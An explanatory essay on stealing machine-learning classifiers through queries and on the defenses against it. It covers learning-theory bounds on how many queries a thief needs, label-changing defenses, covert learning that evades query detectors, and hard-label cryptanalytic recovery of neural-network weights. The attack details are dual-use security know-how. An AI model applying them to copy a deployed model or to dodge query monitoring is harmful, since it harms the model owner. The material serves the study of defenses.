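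Suppose a thief knows that the lender's threshold w is one of 1,000 values, from 0.001 to 1.000, and wants a clone that treats at most 1% of customers differently from the lender's model. After 1,151 random queries, which cost 12 cents, the thief can pick any threshold that fits all the answers and have more than a 99% chance of success. To see why, call a threshold bad if it treats more than 1% of customers differently. Each query has more than a 1% chance of ruling out a given bad threshold, so the chance that this threshold still fits after 1,151 queries is below 0.99^1151, which is less than one in 100,000. There are at most 1,000 bad thresholds, so the chance that any of them still fits is below 1%.

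The same reasoning works for any set of N possible models. To get the error down to ε with probability 1 − δ, a passive thief needs at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random queries. Sets with infinitely many models need another measure of size, the VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that the models in the set can label in every possible combination. For the halfspaces described earlier, d is the number of input features, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a classic result that about (d/ε) · log(1/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ) random examples are enough.

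For neural networks, these guarantees require far more queries than thieves need in practice. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. For at most 5% disagreement, the first formula requires 222 million queries, which would cost $22,000. Oliynyk and colleagues made useful clones with 45,000 queries, partly because they started from networks already trained on other images.

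### What a given share of changed labels can buy

Now suppose the server changes a share c of honest users' labels. The thief sends the same kind of inputs and trains a clone that fits the returned labels to within e of the best fit that any model of the clone's type could achieve. Suppose also that this type includes the original model. The original disagrees with the returned labels on a share c of inputs, so the clone disagrees with them on at most c + e. Whenever the clone and the original give different labels, at least one of them must differ from the returned label. The clone therefore disagrees with the original on at most

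c + (c + e) = 2c + e

of honest inputs. This is an elementary consequence of standard learning theory, and it holds for any number of classes.

If the thief can make enough queries for e to be negligible, the owner must change at least 10% of honest users' labels to keep the clone 20 points away from the original. Changing only 0.5% can keep the clone at most one point away.

With two classes, this takes at most about d(c + e)/e² random queries, ignoring smaller factors, according to the passive-learning bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote. Without a defense the thief needs about d/e queries, so the slowdown factor is at most about 1 + c/e. The table applies these formulas to a halfspace with 64 features and an e of 1%.

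| Labels changed (c) | Greatest disagreement with the original (2c + e) | Queries | Price | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 6,400 | $0.64 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 9,600 | $0.96 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 3% | 12,800 | $1.28 | 2 |
| 5% | 11% | 38,400 | $3.84 | 6 |
| 10% | 21% | 70,400 | $7.04 | 11 |

The query counts assume that the errors in different answers are independent, but an owner can't escape the bound by coordinating them. If the server changes a share c of the n labels that the thief receives, by any scheme, the original mismatches cn of those labels. The best-fitting clone mismatches no more than that, so the two disagree on at most 2cn of the thief's inputs. Because those inputs are a random sample of what honest users send, the clone and the original will disagree about as often on new inputs if the sample is large enough.

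An owner can reach the limit of 2c by answering every query in one region with a coin toss. If the region holds 20% of honest queries, the tosses change 10% of all labels, which is c. An unlucky thief may then end up with a clone that reverses every label in the region and so disagrees with the original classifier on 20% of honest queries, which is 2c. A permanently shifted boundary, like the one that Wang and colleagues analyze, produces a disagreement of only c.

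Changing a label reduces accuracy only slightly where the model is already unsure. Suppose a two-class model is right only 55% of the time on the 20% of queries that get coin tosses. Honest users then lose one percentage point of overall accuracy. A clone that reversed every label in that region would disagree with the original on 20% of queries but lose only two points of accuracy. The coin tosses therefore do more to hinder an attacker who wants an exact copy than one who wants to run a rival service.

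The clone's error rate is also at most c + e higher than the defended service's, because the clone disagrees with the returned labels on at most that fraction of inputs. If the server changes 1% of labels, a thief with enough queries can get a clone that is at most about one percentage point less accurate than the defended service.

All of this describes what a good learner can achieve, and real training may fall short. The thief may also choose a type of model that can't match the original exactly, and the bound then grows by the smallest disagreement with the original that this type allows. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a little-studied defense that exploits this, in which the server answers from an unexpected type of model, such as a decision tree when the thief is trying to fit a halfspace. But the thief can switch to a more flexible type, and the researchers cite an attack that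 used a deep network to copy a linear classifier.

### Thieves without suitable data or enough queries

The bound assumes that the thief's inputs resemble customers' inputs. If they don't, the server can mislead thieves more often than customers.

How well a server can hide a boundary without misleading honest users depends on how much attack queries and honest queries overlap. Their separation can be measured by D, the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that an attack query falls in the set and the probability that an honest query does. A server that misleads a share m of attack queries must mislead a share of at least m − D of honest ones. If D is 1, the two kinds of query never overlap, and honest users need not lose anything. If D is 0.9, a server that misleads 95% of attack queries must mislead at least 5% of honest ones. If D is 0, the server misleads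 both at the same rate.

Judging whole accounts helps because small differences add up over a series of queries, but they add up slowly. If D is 0.01 for one query, it is at most 0.16 for a series of 16 independent queries, so a server that misled half of the thieves' series would have to mislead at least 34% of honest users' series. Thousands of queries from one account might reveal such a small difference, but honest users' records also differ from each other.

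Thieves without suitable data pay more for a clone even when the owner does nothing. Sanyal and colleagues trained their image generator with very weak hints about the original's inputs, using either photographs from ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes or pictures of overlapping shapes on plain backgrounds. They couldn't access the original's gradients, so they used the clone's instead. Their 8 million queries would cost $800 at Amazon's price, compared with $4.50 for querying 45,000 real images.

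Sanyal and colleagues argue that a reasonably accurate model always leaks information that could let someone copy it, and cite theoretical work for the view that "model extraction is inevitable". This claim is too strong for thieves who can send only foreign inputs, since the account-based defense in *D-ADD* made this same attack almost useless with little loss to honest users.

Limiting queries can also hide a boundary without returning wrong labels. In the worst case, a passive thief with n queries can't get the error much below d/n, where d is the number of features. That is 6.4% for 64 features and 1,000 queries. A thief who chooses the queries may do far better, since the active attack on the digit classifier needed only 900 for an almost perfect copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the model, because the number of queries an active learner needs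 to reach error ε can grow as slowly as log(1/ε) or as fast as 1/ε, which is no better than passive learning.

Decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of checks to it, took many more queries to copy in the tests. The attack generated random inputs and was most likely to pay for a label when trees that disagreed about the input fitted the earlier answers about equally well. Copying a tree trained on the Adult census data took 244,188 queries, or about $24. The clone was 80.2% accurate and the original 81.2%.

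A cap of 10,000 queries per account would have stopped that attack if it came from one account, but not if it were spread across 25. The cap would also block honest customers who need more than 10,000 queries, and they would get no answers to the rest instead of wrong ones.

### Models that are too hard to learn

The bounds count queries and ignore computing time. Finding a clone that fits the answers can be much harder than collecting them.

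A parity classifier receives a string of n bits and reports whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of them is odd or even. With correct labels for slightly more than n random strings, a thief can find the subset by solving linear equations. If the server flips a small share of the labels, the equations contradict each other, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset from random strings. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, or LPN.

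*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) uses a version in which the server flips each label with probability 1/√n, which is 1% for strings of n = 10,000 bits. A thief could still solve the equations if none of 10,000 answers were flipped, but the chance of that is about 2 × 10^−44.

Random flipping could protect this classifier from passive thieves while reducing its accuracy by one point. The 2c + e bound still holds, but no known efficient learner finds the fit it requires. Averaging over similar inputs doesn't help, because changing one relevant bit reverses the answer. Most commercial classifiers are different because similar inputs, such as photographs, usually get the same label. The owner has also already trained a model on a sample of these inputs, which suggests that a thief can too.

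A thief who chooses queries can easily find the secret subset by changing one bit of a string at a time. The answer usually reverses if that bit is in the subset, and repeating the test on several strings corrects for the flipped labels. An owner might therefore hope to combine a model that is hard to learn from random inputs with a detector that blocks chosen ones. This would keep thieves from learning anything useful while still giving honest users the model's own labels.

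In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer examines when "observational" defenses can work. These defenses try to detect copying by analyzing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest clients and prevents them from copying the model.

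If a type of model is hard to learn from random examples, a complete and sound defense can be provably secure, because any client it accepts learns no more than random examples would reveal. But Karchmer also proves that, under a strong version of the LPN assumption, no efficient observational defense that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that decision trees of polynomial size can compute. A tree has polynomial size if its number of nodes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. The strong version of the assumption says that LPN stays hard even for algorithms whose running time is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

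The proof builds on Canetti and Karchmer's covert learning. A covert learner chooses queries that look random to any efficient observer but contain a hidden pattern, which the learner can use to interpret the answers. Formally, an efficient program must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers from random examples of the model's behavior alone, and no efficient observer can be able to tell that record from the real one.

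A detector that blocked covert learners but accepted honest users with random queries could tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of covert learning. Any detector must therefore block these honest users or let covert learners through. Canetti and Karchmer use decision trees because researchers think they are hard to learn from random examples but know how to learn them from chosen queries.

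The theorem rules out a general guarantee that monitoring queries can protect any model that is hard to learn from random queries. It doesn't show that detectors fail for image classifiers, because covert queries have to resemble honest ones, and random strings of bits don't resemble photographs. Karchmer extends the covert learning method to other distributions, but only when each feature varies independently of the others and the model depends on few features.

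### Parts of the boundary that customers never reach

Suppose none of the lender's customers has a score between 0.45 and 0.55. The lender can answer queries in that gap at random without harming anyone, and no thief will find out where in the gap the threshold lies. But the thief can still make a copy that is perfect for business purposes, because any threshold in the gap labels every customer as the lender's does.

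Hiding exact details matters more when an attacker wants the model's weights. Before 2024, returning only labels seemed to protect the weights. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues report that earlier researchers who recovered weights from raw scores had all described label-only answers as a defense. Their own attack was the first to get around this defense, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

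*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a much faster method that uses only the shape of the decision boundary. It applies to networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The decision boundary is made of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds the boundary by bisecting between two inputs with different labels, then follows a flat piece until it bends. After finding enough bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out its weights, apart from their scale and sign, and then determine the sign by following the boundary further. The attacker recovers the first layer this way, then the next.

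Carlini and colleagues tested the steps on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 52% accuracy. On a 256-core computer, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and the signs about 8.5. But they used information a real attacker wouldn't have. Their software calculated the boundary's direction from the network's own weights, and they assumed the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The 16 hours also don't include the slow step of sorting the bends by neuron.

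Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way of sorting the bends that speeds up the attack by several orders of magnitude. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports the first complete attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels. The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than images.

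An owner can probably disrupt such attacks without affecting honest users, because the attacks rely on inputs that no customer would send. In the sign-recovery test, for example, Carlini and colleagues started from random inputs with values between −5 and 5, whereas the pixels of real images ran from 0 to 1. A server could reject values outside that range. It could also round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that ordinary images use, which would make a bend hard to locate precisely. NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025) announced the first working defense designed for attacks of this kind.

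None of these measures would stop a thief from training a clone on ordinary images and correct labels. Neurons that almost never switch off can block weight recovery, but even they may not protect much. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* describes how an attacker can study neurons in the next layer to build a network that gives the same answers whenever the blocking neuron is on, which is nearly always.

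### Three meanings of a wrong answer

Whether an owner must answer honest queries wrongly depends on what "wrongly" means. An answer can be wrong because it differs from the model's own label, because it is false, or because it labels an input that has no right answer. The table compares these three meanings for a two-class model that gets 900 of every 1,000 honest queries right. The last column gives the lowest accuracy a clone could have if the thief sends unlimited honest-looking queries and finds the best fit.

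| What the server does | Honest labels that differ from the model's | Honest labels that are false | Lowest clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the model's own labels | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Changes labels only for meaningless inputs | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Corrects the model's 100 mistakes | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Changes 100 correct labels | 100 | 200 | 70% |

To hide how the model labels the inputs that customers send, the server has to return something other than the model's label for some of them. The 2c + e bound sets the minimum number of these inputs.

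Those changed labels can be true. The server could correct the model's mistakes, perhaps with help from human experts, or give a coarser but true answer, as Eidem and Jacobson propose. But corrections help a thief who wants an accurate clone. If every returned label is true, the best-fitting clone is at least as accurate as the original. Corrections hide only the original's mistakes, and they hide them from customers too. To make the clone less accurate than the original, the server has to return some false labels.

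An owner can freely change only the labels for meaningless inputs. A dog-breed classifier has no right answer for a picture of a cat or a screen of random noise, so an honest user loses nothing if the label is misleading. Such labels can hinder thieves who have no suitable data and attackers seeking the exact weights. But an input that a detector flags as unusual may still have a right answer. For example, a doctor may be relying on the right answer for an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner.
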